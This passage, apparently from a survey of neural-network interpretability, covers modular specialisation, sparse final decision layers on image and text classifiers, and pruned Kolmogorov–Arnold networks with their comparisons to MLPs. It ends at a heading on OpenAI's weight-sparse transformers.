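*Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), an earlier version of the work, used modules of 100 neurons and measured specialisation in three ways. For the first, the researchers froze a trained module and retrained only a small output layer to recognise one digit or the other. If the accuracy is *a* for the module's own digit and *b* for the other, its specialisation is (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*), so accuracies of 90% and 30% would give 0.5. This measure began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, meaning fewer than 1 in 100 of the possible connections between the modules were present. The second measure, based on correlations, had the same threshold. The third, which identified the weights most useful for each digit, rose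 earlier, but not substantially until Q was above about 0.4.

In later experiments, Béna and Goodman varied the task and the architecture. Specialisation was weaker when the two digits were often the same, because recognising one then revealed much about the other. It was also weaker when both modules received both digits, unless the modules were too small to recognise both. Even in a single network, specialisation could change within a fraction of a run, dropping as soon as well-connected modules exchanged information.

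These conditions may explain why Clune and colleagues found separate functions at a Q of only 0.42, since their networks had very few neurons and the left and right halves of the task were easy to separate. The scores are not directly comparable, however, because the highest possible Q depends on the number of modules. Béna and Goodman also point out that two studies that produced modules by penalizing connections each needed an additional technique.

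Golechha and colleagues used the loss term mentioned in the previous section to impose modules on larger networks. It rewards a layer for keeping its weights inside four equal clusters, fixed in advance. Their measure of clusterability is

C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

With k clusters of equal size, random weights give a C of about 1/k. In an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, the best division found into two clusters had a C of about 0.6, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. Training with the reward could raise C a lot. A one-layer transformer solved modular addition completely with every component fully divided.

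To see what the clusters did, the researchers switched off one cluster at a time, or all but one. On CIFAR-10, a cluster could be both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but clusters in networks trained without the reward also specialised in particular classes. In Gemma-1B, a language model trained further on chemistry questions, clusters hardly specialised by topic with or without the reward, and the modular version performed worse. *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024), an earlier paper on the approach, had a more favourable conclusion in its title. Golechha withdrew it in July 2025.

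The main benefit was the smaller circuits mentioned in the previous section. The researchers found them with an automated method that removed every connection that did not contribute to recognising a given CIFAR-10 class. On average, the circuits in the ordinary network had 61.25% more parameters than those in the modular one. Training rewarded the network for weakening only 1,024 connections out of 271,424 parameters, so deleting those connections cannot account for the difference. Training must have reorganised the rest of the network as well. The researchers measured circuit size only in small image classifiers because the search required too much computation for the language models.

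Specialisation may depend more on how a network uses its modules than on how it connects them. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) divides a layer into modules but leaves the weights unrestricted. For each image, only the module with the strongest total activation stays on. A term in the loss rewards the network for activating one module much more strongly than the others on each image, and for using all the modules about equally across a batch. Without the reward for equal use, one module could improve faster than the rest and end up being used for every image.

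On 100 classes from ImageNet, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance, although the routing term did not use the labels. A version of Golechha and colleagues' clustering method carried much less information about class. When the researchers kept all the modules on during training, the modules still came to favour different classes but did not work well without one another. The successful version therefore relies on activation sparsity rather than weight sparsity.

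## Sparse final layers on image and text classifiers

The wiring penalties in the previous section apply to a whole network, and they produced readable diagrams only for small networks. A less ambitious approach makes only the last layer of a large network sparse and leaves the rest dense.

In a typical classifier, the layers before the last one turn an input into a list of numbers, called deep features. The last layer, or decision layer, is linear. It gives each class a score, which is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet its decision layer has about two million weights. If most of them were zero, a person could list the few features that determine each class's score, as in a sparse regression. But the features would still be unlabeled, and the network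 that computes them would be as complicated as before.

### From an empty layer to a dense one

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the features of trained networks fixed and fitted new decision layers to them with the elastic net. For a single numerical output, the method solves

minimise (1/2N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ[α Σⱼ |βⱼ| + ½(1 − α) Σⱼ βⱼ²]

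where xᵢⱼ is the value of feature j on example i, rescaled so that every feature has the same mean and variance. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α sets how much of it is L1 rather than ridge. For classifiers, a classification loss replaces the squared error.

The solver finds the solution for 100 values of λ. It starts with the smallest value that makes every coefficient zero and ends at a thousandth of that. The resulting series of layers, from empty to nearly dense, is the regularisation path. Suppose that three unrelated features would have coefficients of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.05 without a penalty, and that α = 0.99. A coefficient a then becomes (a − λα)/(1 + λ(1 − α)), or zero if λα is larger than a:

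| λ | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

Existing software was too slow for a dataset the size of ImageNet. The standard program, glmnet, adjusts one coefficient at a time. Wong and colleagues wrote a solver called glm-saga, which adjusts all of them at once using the gradient on a small batch of examples. Such gradients are noisy, so the solver remembers the last gradient it computed for each example and moves the coefficients against

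g − g′ + ḡ

where g is the new gradient on the batch, g′ is the remembered gradient for the same examples and ḡ is the average of all the remembered gradients. It then shrinks the coefficients and sets the smallest to exactly zero. In a linear model, each example's gradient is its prediction error multiplied by its features, so the solver only has to store the errors. With 50,000 images, glm-saga computed the path in 33 minutes and glmnet took 776, although glm-saga ran on a graphics card and glmnet on an ordinary processor. The path for all of ImageNet took about six hours.

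To choose one layer from the path, the researchers set aside a tenth of the training data and measured every layer's accuracy on it. They took the sparsest layer whose accuracy was within 5% of the best. They describe this threshold as illustrative, and someone who needed more accuracy could pick a denser layer.

### Accuracy with most of the layer removed

On ImageNet, the sparse layers used roughly 20 to 30 features per class instead of 2,048. The toxic-comment classifiers, built on the language model BERT, used fewer than ten. The table shows test accuracy in percent, first with the whole decision layer and then with only the features with the largest weights (ten for images, five for text). The "robust" network is a ResNet-50 trained to resist small input changes designed to mislead it.

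| Task | Dense | Sparse | Dense, top features | Sparse, top features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.0 | 72.2 | 58.5 | 69.8 |
| ImageNet, robust | 61.2 | 60.0 | 29.0 | 45.8 |
| Ten types of scene | 83.3 | 77.4 | 83.6 | 77.4 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 91.5 | 90.4 | 53.1 | 90.4 |
| Toxic comments | 83.3 | 82.5 | 55.4 | 82.3 |
| Insults | 72.7 | 77.1 | 50.0 | 75.8 |

The cost was usually one or two percentage points, but not always. A second BERT classifier lost 8.5 points at detecting threats.

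The last two columns show the results of keeping the dense layer and reading only its largest weights. This shortcut is misleading in most of these tasks because the many small weights matter too. The text classifiers' accuracy fell almost to the 50% expected from guessing. Their top five features may still carry information, since removing the other features could have pushed nearly every score to the same side of the threshold.

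### Whether people can predict the classifier

Wong and colleagues tested understanding with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw five features that the robust network uses for one ImageNet class, along with their weights, but not the name of the class. Each feature appeared as a synthetic image generated to activate it strongly. The worker chose which of three photographs best matched the features. The correct answer was the one to which the network assigned the highest probability for the class, even if the photograph showed something else.

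Each type of layer had 1,000 tasks. Five workers did each task, and their votes were weighted by their confidence. The weighted vote was correct in 63.0% of tasks for the sparse layer and 35.6% for the dense one, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The advantage remained when the correct photograph came from a different class (57.3% against 30.6%), so workers were not just recognising the object.

The five features were chosen at random from those whose weight was at least 5% of the largest. The sparse layer used 39 features per class on average in this experiment, so five of them accounted for much more of the decision than five from the dense layer would. This is an advantage of sparsity, but workers might have done better with the dense layer if they had seen its five most important features.

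In another experiment, this time with a standard ResNet-50, workers looked at photographs from two classes that strongly activated the same feature and said whether the photographs shared a pattern. Workers found a pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse layer. The features were the same in both conditions, so the sparse layer apparently relied more on features that people could recognise.

### A biased comment classifier and other errors

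The most useful example of debugging involves two BERT models that detect toxic comments. The older one, Toxic-BERT, was more likely to label a comment toxic if it mentioned a religion, nationality or sexual identity. Its developers trained a second model, Debiased-BERT, to remove this bias.

The researchers used LIME, a method that estimates how much each word in a sentence contributes to a result, to list the words that most raised or lowered each feature. In the sparse version of Toxic-BERT, identity words made up 27% of the words listed for features that indicated toxicity. For the dense layer's ten most heavily weighted features, they made up only 7.5%, so the link between identity words and toxicity was harder to see.

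In Debiased-BERT, such words no longer counted as evidence of toxicity, but they made up 43% of the words for features that indicated a comment was *not* toxic. The training seemed to have reversed the bias instead of removing it. To check this, the researchers added the word "christianity" to the end of comments that the sparse model had correctly labelled toxic. The sparse model then labelled 74.4% of them non-toxic. The original dense model labelled 62.2% of the same altered comments non-toxic, so the problem found in the sparse layer also affected the dense model.

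The size of the effect is less certain. In the three examples the paper prints, the score started at 0.51 or 0.52, barely above the threshold of 0.5, and fell by 0.03 to 0.06. The paper gives no comparison with unrelated words, which might also have changed some labels.

Sparse layers can also help explain individual mistakes. Suppose a classifier wrongly prefers class p to the correct class l. Feature i contributes

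γᵢ = (Wₚᵢ − Wₗᵢ)fᵢ

to the difference between their scores, where fᵢ is the feature's activation and W holds the weights. If the activation is 3 and the weights are 0.5 for the wrong class and 0.1 for the correct one, the feature contributes 1.2. If the wrong class is ahead by only 0.9, setting this feature to zero puts the correct class in front.

In the robust network with a sparse layer, removing the largest contributing feature corrected 5,673 errors, or about 26% of the total. (The paper's main text gives over 30%, but the count works out to the lower figure.) Many of these errors had a visible cause. Workers shown a sample of the images judged that the responsible feature matched the image in 70.7% of cases, compared with 16.6% for a random feature.

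The same approach exposed spurious correlations in ImageNet classifiers. Workers identified water as a pattern behind the class "snorkel" and chain-link fences as a pattern behind "ballplayer". When the researchers edited water or a fence into photographs of other things, the sparse classifier changed its answer to the associated class, while the dense one did so only in some cases.

### Five features per class

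Even 20 to 30 features are a lot for a person to keep in mind. Restricting the elastic net to five features per class reduces ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet to 58.0%, because the network learned its features for a final layer that could use all of them. The classes together would still use 1,627 different features, and someone would have to interpret every one to understand the whole classifier.

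Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Take 5*, addressed both problems with the SLDD-Model ("sparse low-dimensional decision"). They selected 50 features, used glm-saga to connect each class to an average of five of them, and then retrained the rest of the network with those connections fixed. On ImageNet, accuracy was 44.8% before retraining and 72.8% afterwards, compared with 76.1% for the dense network. Fifty features are enough to distinguish 1,000 classes because there are more than two million ways to choose five of them.

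Before selecting the features, the method usually trains the dense network with an extra loss that rewards features for responding to different parts of the image. At each position, only the strongest feature counts towards the reward, so two features that respond to the same place add less to it than two that respond to different places. With 50 features, this raised accuracy on CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, from 83.4% to 84.0%.

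The paper reports that the SLDD-Model keeps 97% to 100% of the dense network's accuracy on four datasets of birds, cars and aircraft. The 100% is for the aircraft model compared with a dense network trained without the extra loss. Compared with dense networks trained with that loss, the range is about 97% to 99%. On ImageNet, the model keeps about 96%.

*Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) also simplifies the weights. Each feature counts for a class, against it, or not at all, and all nonzero weights have the same size. The method alternates between choosing these connections and retraining the features, so it can drop connections that relied on accidental patterns.

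They tested this on TravelingBirds, a version of the bird dataset that gives each species its own type of background in training but a random one in testing. The dense network reached 39.4% accuracy and Q-SENN reached 67.3%. Simplifying the weights explains little of this gain, because the SLDD-Model already reached 64.1%. Sparsity alone doesn't explain it either, since a five-feature layer fitted to fixed features reached only 36.0%. The improvement must come mainly from the other changes, such as retraining with few features and the extra loss.

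Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *QPM*, gave every class exactly five features, each with a weight of 1, and removed the constants and negative weights. A class's score is then just the sum of its five features. The method chooses the features and connections together by solving

maximise Σ a_cd w_cd s_d − Σ r_de s_d s_e + Σ b_d s_d

Here s_d is 1 if the method keeps feature d, and w_cd is 1 if it connects that feature to class c. The number a_cd is the correlation between the feature and the class, r_de is the similarity of two features, and b_d is higher for features that respond to a small part of the image. The method must keep exactly 50 features, and no two classes may have the same five.

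Equal weights make classes easy to compare. In one ImageNet model, Rottweilers and Dobermans share four features, and each breed has its own feature for the head. The shared features cancel, so

score(Rottweiler) − score(Doberman) = f(Rottweiler head) − f(Doberman head)

The model should therefore confuse the breeds when the head isn't visible, and Norrenbrock and colleagues show photographs where it does. Another breed, the black and tan coonhound, has both head features, and the model can confuse it with either breed when little except the head is visible.

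Such close pairs are uncommon in QPM. *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) adds a constraint that makes many similar classes share all but one of their features. The model can also return a set of similar classes when its prediction is uncertain. To include the right bird species 95% of the time, these sets needed an average of 9.1 species per image, compared with 2.4 for a standard method that ignores the explanation.

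The table compares the accuracy of these methods on ResNet-50. Stanford Cars contains 196 types of car.

| Decision layer | Features in total | Birds (CUB) | Stanford Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2,048 | 86.6% | 92.1% | 76.1% |
| Elastic net, five per class | 807–1,627 | 78.0% | 86.8% | 58.0% |
| SLDD-Model | 50 | 84.5% | 91.1% | 72.7% |
| Q-SENN | 50 | 84.7% | 91.5% | 74.3% |
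| QPM | 50 | 85.1% | 91.8% | 74.2% |
| CHiQPM | 50 | 85.3% | 91.9% | 75.3% |

Many image classifiers now start from a large general-purpose model, which takes a lot of compute to retrain. In *DINO-QPM*, Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn (2026) left one such model, DINOv2, unchanged. They trained a small MLP to convert DINOv2's description of each image patch into new features, averaged these over the patches and added a QPM layer. Accuracy was 88.3% on birds and 94.0% on cars, compared with 87.9% and 91.7% for an ordinary linear layer on DINOv2's summary of the whole image. A version with 40 features in total and four per class did equally well.

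So a sparse decision layer need not reduce accuracy, though the comparison favours DINO-QPM because it has an MLP and the linear layer did not. With the MLP but a dense decision layer, accuracy was 78.1% on birds and 92.9% on cars. The results also depend on the underlying model. DINO-QPM's accuracy on birds fell to 86.5% with a larger DINOv2 and to 37.1% with the original DINO.

Zimmermann and colleagues also measured how much of the activation behind each decision fell on the bird rather than the background. The share was 95.0% for DINO-QPM and 42.6% for the linear layer. A variant that classified images from DINOv2's overall summary scored 99.2%, even though its activation maps had no direct connection to the features it used. A high score therefore does not guarantee that a map shows the basis for a decision.

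### Short lists of unexplained features

The main objection to all these methods is that a decision based on opaque features is still opaque, even if there are only a few of them. With QPM, anyone can check that a dog's score is the sum of five numbers and see which one decided the result. Given the features, this explains the decision exactly. But each number comes from a dense network with over 20 million weights, and understanding a feature requires knowing what will activate it, including in images nobody has inspected.

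Shortening the list of features may even make each one harder to understand. With five out of 50 features per class, the average feature is used for 20 of the 200 bird species, or 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so it may have to respond to several different things. With many more features, though, some could become detectors for a single class, and a feature that detects only Dobermans would not explain how the network recognises a Doberman.

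Existing tools can show, to some extent, what a feature responds to. In experiments by Wong and colleagues, workers could use synthetic images to predict the classifier's choices. But these images are often hard to interpret for standard networks, so the researchers used the robust network, whose accuracy with a dense layer was 61.2%, compared with 74.0% for the standard network.

Another reply is that retraining under a sparse layer makes the features clearer. This can be tested on the bird dataset, because people have labelled its images with 312 attributes, such as bill shape and eye colour. The *Q-SENN* paper takes the attribute that best matches each feature and measures how much the feature's activation rises when that attribute is present, relative to the feature's average activation. The mean score was 1.0 for the dense network, 1.9 for the SLDD-Model and 2.2 for Q-SENN. Fitting a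 sparse layer without retraining left the score at 1.0. Retraining seems to help, but the resulting explanations apply to the retrained network rather than the original one.

Concept labels can also help name the features. In the SLDD-Model, Norrenbrock and colleagues matched one feature to needle-shaped bills and, by inspecting images, another to aircraft with four engines. Other features matched no particular attribute, and the researchers concede that naming all of them is still difficult. Q-SENN comes with a method that uses a model trained on images and text to propose names automatically.

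A concept bottleneck model learns to predict labelled concepts first and then uses them to choose a class. One such model scored 3.0 on the attribute test, higher than Q-SENN, but was less accurate on birds (82.2% against 85.9%). It also needs concept labels, which ImageNet doesn't have. Norrenbrock and colleagues note earlier research suggesting that the concept scores can contain hidden extra information when the whole model is trained together.

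A feature's name can also be right for some classes and wrong for others. QPM distinguishes the bronzed cowbird from the shiny cowbird by a feature that appears to detect the bronzed cowbird's red eye. Among images of these two species, the feature's activation rose by almost four times its average when the red eye was visible. Across all 200 species, it was much less sensitive to red eyes because it also responded to other things. Norrenbrock and colleagues suggest that such features are polysemantic overall but have one meaning among similar classes, though they offer this feature only as anecdotal evidence. If they are right, "red eye" explains why the model chose one cowbird over the other, but not why the feature is active on an image of an unrelated bird.

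## Pruned Kolmogorov–Arnold networks and the formulas read from them

A sparse decision layer leaves a dense, unexplained network beneath it. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) is designed to make every layer readable, so that someone can prune the network and write what remains as a formula. Ziming Liu and Max Tegmark, two of the inventors of brain-inspired modular training, developed KANs with six colleagues for small scientific problems. The method can recover exact formulas, but its successes depend on human choices, and a formula that fits the data closely can still be wrong.

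### Curves instead of weights

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, replaced each weight of an MLP with a learned function of one variable. The nodes have no activation function and only add:

xⱼ′ = Σᵢ φⱼᵢ(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the value at node i, φⱼᵢ is the function on the connection (or edge) from i to j, and xⱼ′ is the value at node j in the next layer. A list of layer sizes describes the network's shape. Computing the distance between two numbers took six weights in the first section, but it takes only three edges in a [2, 1, 1] KAN. The edges from the inputs compute x₁ and −x₂, the hidden node adds them, and the last edge takes the absolute value.

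The name comes from a theorem that the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold established in the 1950s. For any continuous function f of n variables between 0 and 1, there are continuous one-variable functions Φ and φ such that

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p φ_qp(x_p) )

where q runs from 1 to 2n + 1 and p from 1 to n. So addition is the only operation that has to combine variables. The product of two positive numbers, for instance, is xy = exp(log x + log y).

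The one-variable functions in the theorem can be jagged or even fractal, in which case training may never find them and a person could not read them. According to Quanta Magazine's *Novel Architecture Makes Neural Networks More Understandable*, Liu's first prototypes had two layers, as in the theorem, and performed poorly on scientific tasks.

Liu and colleagues therefore added layers. A three-layer network can represent exp(sin(x₁² + x₂²) + sin(x₃² + x₄²)) with smooth curves, but a two-layer network may not be able to. The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem does not cover deeper networks, so the approach relies on scientific functions usually having a similarly simple structure.

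An edge is also much larger than a weight. KANs represent each curve by a spline, which joins polynomial pieces smoothly. Yu, Yu and Wang (2024), in *KAN or MLP*, counted the parameters in a layer with d_in inputs and d_out outputs:

KAN: d_in × d_out × (G + k + 3) + d_out

MLP: d_in × d_out + d_out

G is the number of intervals in each spline, and k is the degree of the spline's polynomial pieces, usually 3. With 200 intervals, the three-edge KAN has 620 parameters. An MLP with two inputs, two hidden layers of 20 neurons and one output has 460 connections and 501 parameters. Pruning simplifies a KAN's diagram, but the KAN can still have more parameters than an MLP with many more connections.

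The extra parameters make the curves more precise. Liu and colleagues prove that if a smooth representation exists, the smallest achievable error with cubic splines falls at least as fast as 1/G⁴, where G is the number of intervals, regardless of the number of inputs. At that rate, doubling the intervals would cut the error by a factor of 16. In one of their tests, the error fell more slowly, at roughly 1/G³.

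### From a wide network to a formula

Suppose someone has data from the function exp(sin(πx) + y²) but does not know the formula. They start with a [2, 5, 1] KAN, which has 15 edges. Each edge computes

φ(x) = w_b x/(1 + e^(−x)) + w_s Σᵢ cᵢBᵢ(x)

The first term is a fixed smooth curve, and the second is the spline. Each Bᵢ is a bump that is nonzero over only a few neighbouring intervals, so changing its coefficient cᵢ changes the curve only there. Training usually starts with a few intervals. To add more, the software fits a finer spline to the existing one and then resumes training.

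Training also has to concentrate the computation in a few edges. An edge has no single weight to penalise, so Liu and colleagues define its L1 norm as the average absolute value of its output over the data. They minimise

ℓ = ℓ_pred + λ Σ (μ₁ Σᵢ nᵢ − μ₂ Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

where ℓ_pred is the prediction loss and the outer sum is over layers. Within a layer, nᵢ is the norm of edge i, and pᵢ is its share of the layer's total. The last term is the entropy, which is low when a few edges account for most of the total.

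The L1 penalty alone left many duplicate curves. It is the same for two edges with norms of 1 and 1 as for two with norms of 2 and 0, as in the lasso with identical variables. The added entropy term favours a single edge, because the entropy is 0.69 for the equal split and 0 for the other.

After training, the software computes two scores for each hidden node, the largest norm among its incoming edges and the largest among its outgoing edges. It keeps the node only if both scores exceed 0.01. In this example, it removes four of the five hidden nodes, which leaves a [2, 1, 1] network with three edges.

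The remaining curves look like a sine wave, a parabola and an exponential. The user can assign these functions by hand or ask the software to suggest matches from a library. Either way, the match has to allow for shifting and stretching. If the hidden node held 2(sin(πx) + y²) + 3 rather than sin(πx) + y², the last edge could compensate by computing exp(0.5s − 1.5) from the node's value s. The software therefore fits

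y ≈ c f(ax + b) + d

to the inputs x and outputs y of each edge. It searches over a and b and finds c and d by linear regression.

With the functions fixed, further training adjusts only these constants. The loss falls to machine precision, and the resulting formula is 1.0e^(1.0y² + 1.0 sin(3.14x)). Such a small loss is strong evidence for a formula when the data have no noise, but this check is rarely possible with real measurements.

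The pruned network may also represent the right function in an unfamiliar way. A KAN trained to multiply x and y used the identity 2xy = (x + y)² − (x² + y²). Another learned the relativistic rule for adding velocities, (u + v)/(1 + uv). Liu and colleagues expected this to need five layers, but the pruned network had two, which is possible because the rule equals tanh(artanh u + artanh v). Physicists call artanh u the rapidity. Someone who did not know this concept might discover it from the network, or might find the smaller network harder to understand.

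### Knots and localised electrons

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, and its invariants are quantities that stay the same when the loop bends or stretches. Researchers in an earlier DeepMind project trained an MLP with about 300,000 parameters to predict one invariant, the signature, from others, with 78.0% accuracy. Liu and colleagues reached 81.6% with a [17, 1, 14] KAN of about 200 parameters. But they later added a note that a group at Georgia Tech had reached 80% with an MLP of only 60 parameters, so the problem did not need a large network of either kind.

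The KAN's diagram showed that the signature depended mainly on three of the 17 inputs: the longitudinal translation, L, and the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation, r and m. A KAN trained on these three inputs alone was 78.2% accurate. DeepMind's researchers had found that m mattered most, whereas the KAN relied most on r. Further tests by Liu and colleagues supported the KAN's preference for r over m, with 65.0% accuracy from r alone and 43.8% from m alone.

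The table compares formulas from KANs with the one that mathematicians had developed after studying DeepMind's network.

| Source of formula | Added assumption | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians: Lr/(r² + m²) | – | 83.1% |
| [3, 1] KAN | None | 62.6% |
| [3, 1, 1] KAN | None | 71.9% |
| [3, 2, 1] KAN | None | 84.0% |
| [3, 2, 1] KAN | The formula is a ratio of polynomials | 82.8% |
| Two [3, 1] KANs | One divided by the other | 77.8% |

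The most accurate formula is a long expression of nested exponentials, sines and tangents that offers little insight. The researchers got a formula close to the mathematicians' version only after assuming it was a ratio of polynomials. After rescaling, this formula is Lr/(1.27r² + 0.74m² + 0.65m). The researchers also used 200 networks to search for other relations and found three groups of related invariants, but all the relations were already known and one was true by definition.

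The physics examples concern Anderson localisation, in which disorder traps electrons instead of letting them spread through a material. In some models a boundary called the mobility edge separates trapped states from extended ones. For one such model the boundary is

αE + 2V − 2 = 0

where E is the energy, V is the strength of the irregular potential and α controls its shape. Liu and colleagues fixed the KAN's last curve as a sigmoid, since the task was to classify states. After seeing that most of the other curves were nearly straight or parabolic, they limited the library to linear and quadratic functions. The resulting formula was 99.0% accurate:

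1.52E² + 21.06αE + 0.66E + 3.55α² + 0.91α + 45.13V − 54.45 = 0

They suggest that a user could get close to the true answer by dropping the small terms and rounding the coefficients. Dividing by 21.06 and keeping the three largest terms gives αE + 2.14V − 2.59 = 0. This equation has the right structure, but its constant rounds to −3 instead of −2.

A harder model has the boundary V cosh p = E + exp p, where p controls how quickly the coupling between sites weakens with distance. A [4, 2, 1, 1] KAN reached about 75% accuracy. A wider KAN reached 98.4%, and was still 97.7% accurate after being pruned to the smaller shape. Automatic matching then produced a long formula that was 97.1% accurate. Guessing that p enters through cosh gave a shorter formula with 96.6% accuracy, and using only linear and quadratic functions gave one with 95.4%.

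None of these formulas is the true law, which scores 98.6% on the data. The researchers also knew the law in advance, so the example does not test whether a user without that knowledge would make the same choices.

### Tools added in KAN 2.0

*KAN 2.0* (2024) adds nodes that multiply their inputs, so products no longer have to be built from squares. Its compiler converts known formulas into KANs, which users can then expand and train on new data. The compiler worked on all 120 equations in the Feynman dataset, which is drawn from Richard Feynman's physics textbooks.

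A new importance score addresses a weakness of the original norms, which ignore what happens later in the network. An edge can have a large output but feed a node with no effect on the answer. The new score works backwards from the output:

edge score = score of the node it feeds × (spread of the edge's output / spread of that node's total)

Spread here means standard deviation. If an edge's output has a spread of 3 and the node's total has a spread of 5, the edge gets 60% of the node's score. If the node's score is zero, so is the edge's. For the function (x₁² + x₂²)² + (x₃² + x₄²)², the new scores correctly showed that all four variables are equally important, whereas the old norms were higher for x₃ and x₄.

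Other tools are used to find modules. One of them, neuron swapping, comes from brain-inspired modular training. It was tested on a task that takes the majority of each of three groups of three bits, then the majority of the three results. The groups were visible in a KAN's diagram even before swapping, while an MLP's overall structure remained unclear afterwards.

Another tool examines the function a network computes instead of its connections. If f(x₁, x₂) = g(x₁) + h(x₂), changing x₂ does not alter the effect of x₁, so the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ is zero. Repeating such tests produces a tree showing which variables combine first. In two simple examples, the method found the correct tree for both KANs and MLPs, so it does not require a readable network.

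### Formulas that fit without being the law

Once a formula has replaced all the curves, it describes the simplified model exactly, but it may still be wrong about the system that produced the data. *KAN 2.0* describes a network that learned the kinetic energy of a particle moving near the speed of light. The correct final function was x^(−1/2), but x^(1/2) matched the learned curve slightly better. Choosing correctly required knowing that the energy grows without limit as the particle approaches the speed of light.

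Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another example, the network had to learn how stress in a rubber-like material depends on its deformation, which nine numbers Fᵢⱼ describe. The true law for one component is

P₁₂ = 0.42(F₁₁F₂₁ + F₁₂F₂₂ + F₁₃F₂₃)

The researchers first initialised the KAN with a linear law that holds for small deformations. It ended up with

P₁₂ = 0.42(F₁₂ + F₂₁) + 0.44F₁₃F₂₃ − 0.03F₂₁² + 0.02F₁₂²

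and a loss of 0.007, only slightly better than the linear law's 0.01. A KAN with random starting values found the true form, with a loss of 6 × 10⁻⁹. The wrong formula is a fair approximation because F₁₁ and F₂₂ stayed within 0.2 of 1 in the data, so multiplying by them changed little. Its error would grow for larger deformations.

Random starting values can also affect the result. Relativistic mass is m₀γ, where m₀ is the mass at rest and γ depends on β, the particle's speed as a fraction of the speed of light. When *KAN 2.0* supplied both β and γ as inputs, one run used only γ and another used both. To find out which inputs were needed, the researchers deleted each in turn from a trained network and retrained it. The error was 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ without γ and 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ without β. In the original example with the sine and parabola, Liu and colleagues found that some random seeds and splines with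 too few intervals left more edges than necessary.

The function library also limits the formulas, because a library without the right function can only supply an approximation. Liu and colleagues point out that a KAN can still draw the curve in such cases, as it did for a rapidly oscillating Bessel function. *KAN-SR* (2025) chooses from a library that includes polynomials, exponentials and functions common in biology. It can pick the closest match or use a score that multiplies the error by 5 for each unit of complexity, so a more complicated function has to fit much better.

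They present this as an advantage over symbolic regression, which searches directly for a formula and often returns nothing useful when it fails. A KAN at least lets the user see which variables matter and try another hypothesis. However, *Symbolic–KAN* (2026) says that reading a compact equation directly from a basic KAN "remains challenging", especially with many variables. Its own network chooses between discrete symbolic functions during training.

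*In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) keeps the ordinary network but chooses each edge's function by its effect on the whole network's loss. Matching each curve separately can select a function that looks right on its own edge but makes the network less accurate. The paper uses ten Feynman equations to test whether small changes in the training and conversion settings greatly alter the formula or its accuracy. A stable formula with a low test error may still be wrong, so the share of known equations that a method recovers exactly would be a more direct measure of correctness.

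### Comparisons with MLPs

KANs might be worth using even when no formula can be read from them, if they were more accurate than MLPs. Liu and colleagues found that KANs fitted special functions, such as Bessel functions, with less error than MLPs with the same number of parameters. On the Feynman equations, the two had similar error on average. The KANs usually took about ten times as long to train as MLPs with the same number of parameters.

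Yu and colleagues compared KANs and MLPs with equal numbers of parameters and with equal numbers of arithmetic operations. With equal parameters, KANs did better on seven of eight formula-fitting tasks. With equal operations, the two were about level, as KANs did better on two tasks and worse on one. By their formula, a cubic spline with five intervals takes about 262 operations per edge, compared with two for an ordinary weight. MLPs did better on six of eight general machine-learning datasets, all eight image datasets and both audio datasets.

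Yu and colleagues also gave MLPs learned spline activations, and these networks matched or beat KANs on every formula task. So the accuracy seems to come from the learned curves and not from placing them on edges. The placement may matter more for interpretability. When Liu and colleagues put learned curves on the nodes instead, the weight matrices between them remained and made the diagrams much harder to read.

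Newer comparisons have no consistent winner. KANs were more accurate on nine of the 12 classification datasets in *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026). MLPs were slightly but consistently better at predicting airflow in *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), although the best KAN was much smaller and trained faster.

Some of the differences between KANs and MLPs come from how researchers set up the MLP. *Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* (2026) found that a KAN reached an energy 0.0009 lower than an MLP with default settings. Changing the MLP's activation function and tuning its learning rate reduced the gap to less than 0.0001.

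The evidence on noise is also mixed. In *Can KAN Work?* (2024), image classifiers with KAN layers lost more accuracy than an ordinary convolutional network when the researchers corrupted 10% to 50% of the labels. *Projective Kolmogorov Arnold Neural Networks (P-KANs)* (2025) reports that standard KANs overfit noisy data more than a version with extra constraints on its curves.

In *Holomorphic Neural ODEs with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Interpretable Discovery of Complex Dynamics* (2026), the MLP had a lower error than a KAN variant with 10% noise (0.024 compared with 0.078), even though the noise raised the MLP's error about fifteenfold and the KAN variant's by only 4%.

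*Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks as Implicit Regularizers* (2026) found that a properly regularised MLP could match a KAN's robustness to within one percentage point when classifying stars and other objects. The KAN took 19 times as long to train. Its real advantage, according to the paper, was that its curves showed how the classification depended on measurements such as redshift.

That advantage shrinks as the network grows. *KAN 2.0* notes that even if every curve is easy to read, their combined effect becomes hard to follow, so a KAN may be interpretable only when it is fairly small.

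## How OpenAI trained weight-sparse transformers and what they cost

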